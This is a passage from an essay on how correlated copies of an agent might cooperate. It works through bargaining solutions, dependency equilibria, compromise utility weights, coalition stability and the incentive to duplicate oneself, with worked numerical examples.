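- If they would choose an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- Multiplying one party's utility numbers by a positive constant makes no difference, because the new numbers represent the same preferences.

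The dilemma is symmetrical, so the first two conditions are enough to give each party 3. The others matter when the parties' positions differ. Nash's proof rescales both utility functions so that the outcome with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No feasible pair of gains then adds up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair with (1, 1) would give a product larger than 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetrical square whose edge touches (1, 1). If every point in the square were feasible, the first two conditions would require (1, 1). By the third condition, (1, 1) is still the solution when only the original set is feasible.

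Nash assumes that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes. Two copies that have just separated fit this description better than most people do. But bargaining belongs to cooperative game theory, which allows for binding agreements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) explains. Two copies in separate rooms don't meet this requirement, because they can't sign a contract or even make each other an offer.

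Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, applies bargaining theory to agents who, like Oesterheld's, are too far apart to interact but cooperate because their choices are correlated. They need a way to select a compromise, and he suggests that a simple rule with plausible axioms could serve as a focal point, something that stands out enough for people to converge on it without talking. Each agent would work out what a fair bargain would be and do its own part. Treutlein admits that this rests on a judgement of what is psychologically plausible, not on an analysis of the game. The axioms may identify an outcome for the copies to aim at, but they don't give either copy a reason to do its part.

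### When mutual cooperation is not the best plan

Two copies can do better than 3 each if T is 8 instead of 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of dilemma impure.

| Plan when T is 8 | Each copy expects |
|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 3 |
| Each cooperates with probability 3/4, independently | 3.25 |
| A shared coin decides which copy defects alone | 4 |

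If the copies draw lots independently, both cooperate nine times in sixteen, exactly one defects six times in sixteen, and both defect once in sixteen. The shared coin is better because it always produces exactly one defector. It is also the Nash solution, because its gains of 3 for each copy give the largest product, 9. Nash remarked that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who benefits in the end.

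After the toss, the losing copy is supposed to cooperate and get 0, though it would get 1 by defecting if the winner defects as planned. Correlation between the copies' choices usually helps them cooperate, but here it gives the loser more reason to defect. If breaking the plan is evidence that the other copy breaks it too, a loser that defects should expect the winner to cooperate, since the winner's part is to defect. The loser would then get 8. So an evidential decision theorist that loses the toss has no reason to keep to the plan, unless it has committed itself beforehand or makes updateless choices.

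The lower-scoring plan is easier to sustain. Suppose a copy privately draws a lot marked "cooperate". If following its lot is evidence that the other copy also follows its own, the first copy expects 3 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.25. If disobeying is evidence that the other copy also ignores its lot and defects, disobeying yields only 1. Correlation between the copies can therefore sustain the plan worth 3.25 to each where it can't sustain the plan worth 4.

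Oesterheld describes a larger problem of the same kind, adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people may each send in a reply, and if exactly five do so, those five get a billion dollars each. Everyone agrees that exactly five replies would give the best total, but no one can work out from this whether to reply. If they all reason alike and can't communicate, they do best if each replies with probability 1/4. Exactly five then reply about 20% of the time, which gives each person a 5% chance of winning. If they could pick the five at random in advance, each would have a 25% chance.

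### What correlation permits

Game theorists usually test whether agents acting separately have reason to follow a plan by asking whether it is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. (The Nash bargaining solution is a different idea.) Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. But the test holds the other player's strategy fixed while a player considers alternatives, and evidential decision theorists reject that step.

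*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) proposes a different test. It starts from a joint probability distribution over pairs of choices, which represents the players' beliefs rather than a device they use to randomise. The distribution determines how likely each choice by the other player is, given each choice of one's own. It is a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff for the player who performs it.

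For the standard dilemma, the following distribution qualifies.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| **Defect** | 2/14 | 5/14 |

Given that one copy cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 5/7, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 15/7, or about 2.14. Given that one copy defects, the other cooperates with probability 2/7, so defecting also has an expected payoff of 15/7. Neither act is better, so both can have a positive probability. The copies choose the same act with probability 5/7, which is the threshold at which an evidential decision theorist is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

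This is one of infinitely many equilibria. For any overall probability x of cooperating, there is a symmetrical dependency equilibrium in which each copy expects a payoff of 3(1 + 3x)/(3 + x), which rises from 1 when x is 0 to 3 when x is 1. For the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Spohn finds equilibria in which each player expects 1 + x. He also finds a second family in which the two players' expected payoffs differ, ranging from (1, 2) to (2, 1).

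An act with probability zero needs special treatment, because the distribution doesn't determine what the other player does if one performs it. Spohn uses a sequence of distributions that give every act a positive probability and approach the original one, and compares the payoffs in the limit. (*Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) proposes two alternative definitions for such cases.) The choice of sequence leaves a lot of freedom. For example, both copies certainly cooperating is a dependency equilibrium if, in the rare cases where one defects, the other does too.

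The same construction works more generally. Spohn proved that in a two-player game, any pair of definite acts that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extended the result to many players who are uncertain about each other's goals and circumstances. The proof has the players believe that everyone almost certainly follows the given plan, but that if one player does anything else, the others are playing the Nash equilibrium. Departing from the plan is then evidence that a player will get no more than the equilibrium payoff, so nobody wants to depart.

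The restriction to definite acts matters when T is 8. Letting a coin choose the lone defector isn't a dependency equilibrium of the original game, because the copy that cooperates gets 0 and the one that defects gets 8. It becomes one if the copies choose whether to follow the coin before they see how it lands, because "follow the coin" is then a definite act with an expected payoff of 4 for each. Treutlein treats private lots similarly, extending the concept to games in which players choose from a continuous range of options, such as the probability of cooperating.

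The right kind of correlation can therefore support practically any arrangement that benefits both copies, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one arrangement over another, as Treutlein himself says. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that games of the prisoner's dilemma type have infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than the Nash equilibrium. A typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria, but its dependency equilibria come from a set with many dimensions. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) examines a narrower concept meant to lie between the two.

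Spohn thinks his account improves on the simple argument that copies must act alike and should therefore cooperate. He objects that this argument is too quick, since copies who both defect also act alike, and that it is hard to apply when the players' situations differ. His concept of dependency equilibrium does cover unequal situations. But every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including mutual defection, so favoring cooperation still requires choosing the equilibrium that is better for both, which is easy in the symmetrical dilemma.

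### Alice, Bob and a range of deals

The choice is harder in an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can divide their units between Alice's goal and Bob's. They could be copies of one agent with different goals, but the example doesn't require this. Each unit spent on Alice's goal gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob's goal has diminishing returns, which apply separately to Alice's and Bob's spending because they spend in different places. When either of them spends c units on Bob's goal, that spending gives him √(2c) units of utility.

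If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Both can do better by spending some units on each other's goals. Bob's last few units do little for his goal, while Alice's first few would do a lot, because nobody has spent anything on it where she is. To waste nothing, they should each spend the same amount on Bob's goal. At 1.25 units each, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob still gets 3.16. At 2.5 units each, Bob gets 4.47 and Alice still gets 10. Any amount in between benefits both.

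The Nash solution is at about 1.85 units each. Alice keeps 8.15 units for her own goal and Bob gives her 3.15, so she ends up with 11.31 and Bob with 3.84. Every deal in the range is better for both than acting alone, so every one is a dependency equilibrium, including those that give Alice nearly all the gain. Alice and Bob may be certain that they decide alike and still not know which deal their reasoning leads to.

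### Why everyone should maximise the same sum

Agents who expect to make many decisions may find it easier to agree on a goal than on each separate exchange. Oesterheld therefore proposes that they adopt a compromise utility function, which each agent maximises wherever it is. A theorem by Harsanyi limits the form this function can take. Suppose that whenever every party likes one lottery over outcomes at least as much as another, the compromise function ranks it at least as high. Then, if all the preferences involved obey the standard axioms of expected utility, the compromise function is equivalent to a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, with non-negative weights.

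The condition seems hard to reject, but it doesn't settle much. As Oesterheld points out, giving all the weight to oneself satisfies it. It also doesn't follow that two copies should use the same weights, because the theorem concerns a single compromise function.

Oesterheld extended the argument for cooperating to argue for shared, impartial weights. Two copies in symmetrical positions with many chances to help each other do best if neither favours its own goals. He was moderately confident that biased weights always waste possible gains, but he had no proof.

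In Treutlein's model, each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's actions, and each player maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If all players use the same set of weights, all positive, the outcome is Pareto optimal. The outcome is not Pareto optimal if two players' weights differ in their proportions and the range of results that each player can bring about has a smooth boundary, without corners.

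The example of Alice and Bob shows why. Someone who counts a unit of Bob's utility as worth w units of Alice's does best to spend w²/2 units of the resource on Bob's goal, if they have that many. Suppose both favour themselves, with Alice using a w of 1.5 and Bob a w of 2.5. Alice then spends 1.13 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3.13, which gives her 10.75 and him 4. If both used 2.05, Alice would get 10.80 and Bob 4.10. Both do worse with different weights because the last units Bob spends on his own goal help him less than the same number would if Alice spent them on it.

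The conditions exclude some familiar cases. An agent that wants a high average happiness across the universe doesn't have a utility function made up of separate contributions, since the value of adding a happy population in one place depends on how happy everyone is elsewhere. The standard dilemma also fails the condition, because a copy gives up 2 units by cooperating if the other cooperates and 1 if it defects. Howard's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, meets it, because a cooperator gives the other player 2 units and gives up 1 whatever the other does. But each player can choose only between two acts and mixtures of them, so its range of results has corners. Both players cooperate if each gives the other's payoff more than half the weight of its own, so one can use a weight of 0.6 and the other a weight of 0.9 without losing anything.

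Oesterheld's conclusion also goes further than the theorem. Alice and Bob avoid waste by using the same weights, even if those weights heavily favour Alice, so the claim that the weights should be impartial needs a separate argument.

### The unit of measurement

The weights are hard to choose because utility numbers have no natural unit. If a function u represents what an agent wants, then so does 10u. Copies that share a scoring function also share its unit, but a copy that wants forest and one that wants farmland have no common unit.

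Suppose we multiply copy 2's payoffs in the standard dilemma by ten. Its preferences and choices stay the same. Mutual cooperation now gives a sum of 3 + 30 = 33, while copy 2 defecting alone gives 0 + 50 = 50. Two copies that maximise the sum would therefore have copy 1 cooperate while copy 2 defects, and copy 1 would do worse than if it had never joined the compromise. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two copies' gains, is still mutual cooperation, because multiplying one copy's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten.

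Nash's own example also shows that maximizing the product of the gains can give a different outcome from maximizing their sum. Bill and Jack barter a few possessions, and in the solution Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing the sum would leave it with Bill. But if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. Nash stresses that the utility numbers are arbitrary, so they don't show that Bill wants the ball more than Jack does.

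One standard way to fix the unit of utility is range normalisation, which sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Oesterheld objects that some parties would then have no reason to join the compromise. If a beggar and a millionaire give equal weight to each other's preferences, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and receives little in return. Even between equally powerful agents, range normalisation disadvantages an agent who cares mostly about a rarely attainable outcome, because ordinary decisions barely change that agent's normalised utility.

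Oesterheld considers variance normalisation more promising. It rescales utility functions so that they have the same variance across the possible outcomes, and under certain assumptions it gives every party the same voting power. Treutlein rejects it with an example in which each player can either serve its own goal or do something else. Player 1's alternative helps player 2 but leaves player 1 worse off, while player 2's alternative is worse for both. He calculates the variance by assuming that all four combinations are equally likely.

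| Acts | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each serves its own goal | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 helps player 2, who serves its own goal | −1 | 3 |
| Player 1 serves its own goal, and player 2 does what is worse for both | −3 | −1 |
| Player 1 helps player 2, who does what is worse for both | −4 | 2 |

The two columns have the same variance, so normalising them amounts to adding them up. The second row has the highest sum, 2, but leaves player 1 worse off than without a compromise. Treutlein considers this decisive, because a rational player who expects to lose from a compromise won't take part.

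The example is weaker than it looks because no outcome in it is better for player 1 than acting alone, so a defender of variance normalisation could say that the players have nothing to trade and don't need a compromise. But the same failure occurs between Alice and Bob, who do have something to trade. If every way of dividing their resources is equally likely, equalising the variances gives w = 2.5. Each then spends 3.125 units on Bob's goal, so Bob gets 5 and Alice gets 8.75, less than the 10 she started with.

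| How they set the weight | Weight w on Bob's utility | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | none | 10 | 3.16 |
| Plain sum | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Plain sum after multiplying Bob's numbers by ten | 10 | 0 | 7.63 |
| Equal ranges | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Equal variances | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 |
| Nash solution | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Equal ranges happen to benefit both parties here, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The Nash solution does whenever both can gain, because a product of gains is positive only if both gain. Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome first and deriving the weights from it. For the Nash solution, each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob 0.68, so Bob's weight is 1.92 times Alice's. The copies can still use a single compromise utility function for later decisions, and its weights come from a bargain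 both have reason to accept.

Oesterheld similarly suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain. This again requires comparing one party's units with another's, but he considers this less dangerous here because a bad choice of units would divide the gains unevenly but still leave everyone better off.

Sometimes no weights achieve this. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three people with different tastes own known amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake, and each person's enjoyment rises in proportion to how much they eat. Whatever the weights, the weighted sum is highest when all of each kind of cake goes to the person with the highest weighted taste for it, so at least one of the three gets nothing unless two of them tie. Two copies in the dilemma with a T of 8 have the same problem. With equal weights, the sum is 8 whichever copy defects alone, and with a slightly higher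 weight on copy 1, the sum is highest when copy 1 is always the one to defect. No weighted sum singles out the fair coin toss, but the product of gains does.

The right weights can also depend on when the parties set them. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each operate a machine that makes only one flavour of cake. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send itself one cake or send the other agent 1.2 cakes. Before they know the flavour, equal weights seem fair, and all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour more. If a cake of the preferred flavour counts as 2 and one of the other flavour as 1, and both flavours are equally likely, this plan is worth 2.2 to each agent on average, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own cake. But if they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing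 from the plan and would rather keep its own cake. Under weights that benefit both agents at that point, each would send cake to the other. Doing this for either flavour is worth only 1.8 to each on average before they know which it is. Oesterheld concludes that the agents should commit to the earlier weights before they learn the flavour.

### Dividing gains in proportion to what each could have had

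Nash's critics most often drop his third condition, that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change the solution. Suppose two copies can divide ten coins and get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is five each. Now suppose copy 2 has a purse that holds only five coins. The Nash solution is still five each, because the purse rules out only divisions they wouldn't have chosen. But copy 1 could now object that it is giving up half of the most it could have had, while copy 2 is giving up nothing.

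Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that another set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which takes account of this complaint. Each party's ideal gain is the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. The solution gives both parties the same fraction of their ideal gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With the purse, the ideal gains are ten and five coins, so copy 1 gets 6.67 coins and copy 2 gets 3.33 (if they can divide a coin), which is two thirds of the ideal for each.

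In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier arrived at this division by thinking about concessions. Each party first claims its ideal gain, and its relative concession is the fraction of that gain it gives up. The parties should choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, a rule he called minimax relative concession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* confirms that, for two agents, this is the same as Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. In the standard dilemma with a shared coin, each copy's ideal payoff is 4.33, a gain of 3.33. Under mutual cooperation, each gains 2 and so concedes 40%. Any other outcome requires at least one copy to concede more, so Gauthier's rule also gives each copy a payoff of 3.

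All the rules that treat the parties alike and waste nothing give the same outcome in the symmetrical dilemma, and they can give nearly the same outcome in other cases. Alice and Bob get 11.30 and 3.85 under Gauthier's rule, almost exactly what the Nash solution gives them. Treutlein defines a party's ideal slightly differently, as the most that party could get in any feasible outcome, even one that leaves the other with nothing. Alice then gets 10.96 and Bob 4.02.

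Treutlein prefers the Nash solution. He isn't persuaded that someone with a higher ideal deserves more, and he notes that the Nash solution has more support from models of how bargaining proceeds. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950) derives it both from axioms and from a model of negotiation. In a later model by Ariel Rubinstein, the parties take turns making offers, and their agreement approaches the Nash solution as the risk that talks break down at each step approaches zero. Separated copies can't take turns making offers, so for them these models mainly help to make the solution more prominent. Treutlein counted search results and found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution, though he concedes that this may be partly because it came first and Nash is more famous.

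Prominence matters because the copies have to use the same rule. Suppose each copy secretly writes down how many of the ten coins it claims, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than ten. Copy 1 notices that Gauthier's rule would give it 6.67 coins and finds the argument for that rule convincing. If copy 2 thinks in the same way, it notices that the Nash solution would give it five and finds the argument for that solution convincing. Their claims add up to 11.67, so they get nothing. Oesterheld similarly argues that an agent that accepts a normalisation method because the method favours it learns little from its choice about whether agents harmed by the method will accept it too. The copies' similarity helps them to coordinate only if they choose a rule for reasons that would look the same from either position.

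## What changes when there are more than two copies?

If two copies can't agree on a plan, each acts alone. With three copies, any two can also cooperate without the third. A plan for all three therefore has to satisfy every pair as well as every individual.

### What each group can secure

Cooperative game theory calls a set of players who act together a coalition, and describes a game by what each coalition can secure for its members. One example is the three-player prisoner's dilemma in *Decision Theory Paradox* (2011). A player who cooperates gives 3 units to each of the other two and nothing to itself. A player who defects gives itself 2 units and the others nothing. Suppose three copies play this game, each wants units only for itself, and coalition members can transfer units to each other afterwards. Suppose also that everyone outside the coalition defects.

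| Coalition | Its best plan | Total for its members |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | Defect | 2 |
| Two copies | Both cooperate | 6 |
| All three | All cooperate | 18 |

The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by breaking away. Here it contains every division of the 18 units that gives each copy at least 2 and each pair at least 6. An equal split of 6 each is in the core, and so is a division of 12, 3 and 3. A division of 13, 3 and 2 is not, because the last two copies have 5 units between them and could get 6 by leaving together.

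The core can contain many divisions. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, selects a single division. It gives each copy the average amount it would add to the total if the copies joined the coalition one at a time in a random order. The first copy to join adds 2, the second adds 4 and the third adds 12. Each copy is equally likely to join first, second or third, so each gets the average of these amounts, 6.

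The calculation is more informative when the copies' positions differ. Suppose copy 3 can't help anyone and always keeps its own 2 units. Copies 1 and 2 can still secure 6 together. Either of them can secure 5 with copy 3, by giving it 3 units to add to the 2 it keeps. All three can secure 14. Averaged over the six orders in which the copies could join, copy 3 adds 4.33 and each of the others adds 4.83. Copy 3's average is high even though it helps nobody, because the others' cooperation produces more when there is another copy to receive it. But if copies 1 and 2 cooperate, copy 3 ends up with 8 of the 14 units, and it would have to hand back 3.67 for the division to match these averages.

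Copies that never meet can't transfer gains to one another, so the theory has to describe each coalition by the combinations of payoffs its members can secure, rather than by a total to divide.

### Why a plan that benefits everyone can be unstable

Treutlein studies this second kind of coalition and gives an example with three players. The table shows what each player can contribute to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

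| | Serve own goal | Help one's partner or partners | Help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Player 3** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Players 1 and 2 can help each other and player 3 while giving up little, but player 3 has to give up 3 units to provide half a unit to each of the others.

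| Plan | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serve their own goals | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Players 1 and 2 help only each other | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Both bargaining solutions leave every player better off than if each served only their own goals. But players 1 and 2 would do even better by helping each other and ignoring player 3, so neither solution is in the core. The two-party rules don't account for this because they compare a plan only with complete disagreement.

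Correlation between choices doesn't remove the difficulty. The Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium here, since it gives everyone more than 3. But the proof relies on each player believing that if it departs from the plan, the others will go back to serving themselves. If players 1 and 2 are copies in matching positions, each has good reason to believe instead that whatever leads it to drop player 3 will lead its twin to do the same, while both go on helping each other.

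With more than two players, trade can also run in a circle. Player 1 may help player 2, who helps player 3, who helps player 1, even if no two of them could trade directly. This can increase the gains, but it also makes it easier to receive help without giving any. Treutlein therefore treats stability partly as a test of fairness, since a coalition can leave out a member that contributes too little. Players who can't communicate then have to work out which coalition they belong to, which he expects to make cooperation harder.

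### What outsiders do

Whether a player gains by leaving a coalition depends on how the remaining players respond. In the three-copy dilemma, a copy that leaves gets 2 if the other two defect. If they keep cooperating, it gets its own 2 plus 3 from each of them, or 8. If every copy expects the others to carry on without it, each will insist on at least 8, which would take 24 units when only 18 are available. The core is then empty, meaning that every division gives some coalition a reason to leave.

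Treutlein proves that the core is never empty under two conditions. The first is that utilities add up across players, as in his result about shared weights. The second is that players who leave to form their own coalition expect each outsider to choose the plan that is worst for the departing players, among the plans that are Pareto optimal for whatever coalition the outsider joins. This assumption is pessimistic, but it excludes outright threats, in which outsiders harm themselves to hurt the departing players.

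The proof works by having the whole group combine the plans of its smaller groups. Suppose there are three players, and each possible pair can guarantee its members certain payoffs, with each player guaranteed the same amount in both of its pairs. All three can get these payoffs if each player follows its plan with one partner half the time and its plan with the other partner the rest of the time. While players 1 and 2 follow their joint plan, player 3 gets at least as much from them as its own pairs had counted on from outsiders, because those pairs had assumed that outsiders would contribute as little as possible. Since contributions add up, the two halves together give every player at least its guaranteed payoff. The same construction covers larger groups with other ways of dividing their time, and a theorem that Herbert Scarf published in 1967 shows that the core can't be empty when the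 construction always succeeds.

The construction can fail if the departing players expect outsiders to play a Nash equilibrium, which with additive utilities means that each outsider serves its own goal. In Treutlein's counterexample, each of two players can serve its own goal, a goal the two share, or player 3's goal. Player 3 always does best by serving its own goal.

| What players 1 and 2 do | Each of them gets | Player 3 gets |
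|---|---|---|
| Serve their separate goals | 5 | 15 |
| Serve their shared goal | 8 | 5 |
| Help player 3 | 6 | 17 |

The last plan is better for everyone than the first, but players 1 and 2 would leave it to get 8 each. Player 3 would reject any plan that gave it less than 15, because it expects the others to return to their separate goals if it leaves. No feasible plan gives the players 8, 8 and 15, so the core is empty. Player 3 happens to do better when the other two work separately than when they cooperate. A player can therefore do less for player 3 as a member of a coalition than as the isolated outsider player 3 had counted on, and the proof excludes such cases.

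Player 3's expectation is hard to defend, since the other two have no reason to stop cooperating with each other if it leaves. Under the pessimistic assumption, player 3 can count on only 5, and the outcome of 8, 8 and 5 is stable. Treutlein considers the example a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. He suggests using the best payoff each player can get alone if the other players respond in the worst Pareto optimal way, and says this leads to a stable bargain.

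That suggestion doesn't always work. In his first example, the new disagreement point is still 3 each, so the Nash solution still gives players 1 and 2 only 4.33 each, and they can get 5 each by leaving. Starting from an outcome already in the core does guarantee a stable result, because a bargain that leaves nobody worse off than a stable outcome is itself stable. But someone has to choose that starting point, and doing so decides much of what the players were supposed to bargain over.

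### Do more copies deserve a larger share?

So far each copy has counted as one player, which is less obviously right when several copies have the same goal. Treutlein considers three players who each start with one unit of utility to provide. Players 1 and 2 have the same utility function and player 3 has a different one, so players 1 and 2 each benefit fully from whatever the other does. Cooperation produces a surplus of one unit, which the players can divide between the two goals.

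| Rule | Share for the common goal | Gain for player 1 | Gain for player 2 | Gain for player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Largest sum of gains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each player could gain at most one unit, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives all three the same gain, and half the surplus goes to the goal players 1 and 2 share. The Nash solution gives that goal two thirds, the share s that maximises s × s × (1 − s). Treutlein prefers the Nash solution. If players 1 and 2 had wanted different things, each would have received a third of the surplus, and he thinks it wrong to spend less on the two of them because they agree.

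This is a reasonable complaint about resources, but the two players who share a goal are no worse off for sharing it. Each would have gained a third of a unit with separate goals, whereas even the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them half a unit with a shared goal, because both benefit from the same spending. The Nash solution spends the same amount on behalf of each player, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies each player to the same degree. If two strangers have reached the same view independently, there is some case for counting both. It is harder to see why player 3 should give up part of its share because someone copied player 1.

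Under the Nash solution, an agent could gain by copying itself. If k copies pursue one goal and a single player pursues another, the first goal gets k/(k + 1) of the surplus. Its share rises from half with one copy to 90% with nine, even if the extra eight bring no resources. The other player would then have a reason to copy itself too. If both sides have nine copies, each goal gets half again, and the resources spent on making the extra copies are wasted.

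The incentive to duplicate is weaker for an agent with an indexical goal. Its copies want separate things, so if it duplicates itself, each copy gets a third of the surplus. An agent that expects to be either copy with equal probability therefore expects a third, instead of the half it could have had by not duplicating.

One remedy is to divide an agent's weight among its copies. Treutlein describes an axiom that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed for bargainers who are unsure which type of player they face. It requires the solution to stay the same if a theorist relabels one possible type as two types with the same payoffs and divides its probability between them. Harsanyi and Selten satisfy this by raising each type's gain to the power of its probability before multiplying the gains. The same method works for copies. If two copies each have an exponent of one half, the product is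 s × (1 − s), and their common goal gets half the surplus. This share stays the same however many copies divide the original weight. The practical difficulty is that the bargainers need to know which agents came from which original.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a 2018 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes a related proposal for cooperation between distant agents. It weights each set of values by the number and influence of its supporters, then flattens the weights to correct for founder effects, the accidents of history that make some values more common in a community than they would otherwise be. Deliberate duplication seems to call for the same correction.

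Extra copies can also weaken an agent's position. Suppose player 3 can produce a surplus of one unit with the help of just one of two copies, and each copy wants the surplus for itself. The Shapley value gives player 3 two thirds and each copy one sixth. Together the copies get a third, less than the half that a single agent would get. The core gives player 3 everything, because whichever copy is left out would offer to work for less. If player 3 needs both copies, the Shapley value gives each of the three a third. Having more copies therefore helps most when a deal needs every copy's consent, as in a bargaining model where one refusal returns everyone to the disagreement point.

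### Two correlated copies and a third player

*Decision Theory Paradox* describes a population in which some agents follow timeless decision theory and the rest always defect. Timeless decision theory is a relative of updateless choice in which agents who reason alike take into account that they will choose alike. A simulator repeatedly picks three agents at random, erases their memories, and shows them one another's programs before they choose in private. Payoffs are counted in children, which are near-copies of the agent, and each agent cares only about how many children it has itself.

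| Group | Each correlated agent gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| Three correlated agents | 6 | none present |
| Two correlated agents and one defector | 3 | 8 |
| One correlated agent and two defectors | 2 | 2 |

Two correlated agents who meet a defector get 3 each if they cooperate and 2 each if they defect, so they cooperate. The defector then gets 8, more than anyone gets when all three cooperate. Cooperation benefits both other players, and the correlated agents can't direct it only at each other, so they can prevent this only by defecting and losing a unit each.

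Over many rounds, defectors can spread by free riding on correlated agents. If a fraction p of the population is correlated, a correlated agent has 2 + 2p + 2p² children on average and a defector has 2 + 6p². These averages are equal when p is one half, and the population moves towards that point from either side. Both types then average 3.5 children, compared with 6 in a population without defectors. If defecting instead gives 200 to oneself and cooperating gives 201 to each of the others, defectors end up outnumbering correlated agents a hundred to one.

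A stricter kind of agent, which cooperates only if both other players are of its own kind, eventually outnumbers the other two kinds. When two strict agents meet a defector, they refuse to cooperate and all three players get 2. Refusing leaves each strict agent one unit worse off and the defector six units worse off than if the strict agents had cooperated.

Commenters pointed out that, despite this apparent defeat, the correlated agents had achieved their assigned goal, which was to maximise their own number of children, not their share of a later population. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), a follow-up by the same writer, accepts this answer. Agents who also care about distant descendants should refuse to cooperate unless both other players are like them, provided that the game will last long enough and they don't discount the future too heavily. If the units were final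 payoffs rather than children, tolerating the free rider would be best even in the long run.

Correlated copies should therefore cooperate in a single game, even though the third player does better. They have a reason to refuse if the third player will later use its gains against them, or if refusing can change its behaviour. Suppose the third player chooses first, and the pair has committed to cooperate only if the third player does. The third player then gets 6 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so even a causal decision theorist would cooperate. If the third player defects anyway, each copy gets one unit less than if the pair had cooperated.

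Strictness also has drawbacks. Two strict groups can refuse to cooperate with each other over trivial differences, as two versions of Howard's MIRROR program can. And as one commenter noted, an agent that meets one of its own kind and one unconditional cooperator can get 6 by cooperating, while strict agents in the same position refuse and get 5.

### Paying for what everyone values

Free riding is also the main obstacle in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay about how future people might spend very large resources. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can spend it on something private, such as simulations of themselves, or on something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. They value the private good a thousand times as much per unit, and nobody cares about anyone else's private good. If they all switch to the shared good, each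 gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

Ordinary trade in private goods can't match this when each party's utility rises in proportion to what it receives. Even if two owners with one galaxy each could make both galaxies almost perfect by both their standards, each would only double what it had. A hundredfold gain would need something nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values at once.

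Someone who thinks causally would prefer to keep their own galaxy for private use while the others switch theirs to the shared good. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts. Correlation offers another solution, because an agent that moves a dollar to the shared good should expect every correlated agent to do the same. If it spends the dollar privately, it should expect the others to spend theirs on things it mostly doesn't value.

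Let n be the number of agents who choose alike, m the number whose private spending the agent values (including its own), and v the value of the private good relative to the shared one. Switching to the shared good is worthwhile when n/m is greater than v. For an agent with an indexical goal, m is 1. As in the donation game, a weak correlation can be enough. If an agent's switch makes each of a million others one percentage point more likely to switch, the agent should expect about ten thousand more of them to switch, well above the thousand it needs.

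The gain depends on the agents having different private aims. If they are all copies with the same non-indexical private aim, m equals n and the ratio is 1. Each copy already benefits from the others' private spending, so it has no reason to pay for something it values less. Forethought's authors disagree about how often agents who decide alike have different private aims, and so about how large the gain would be.

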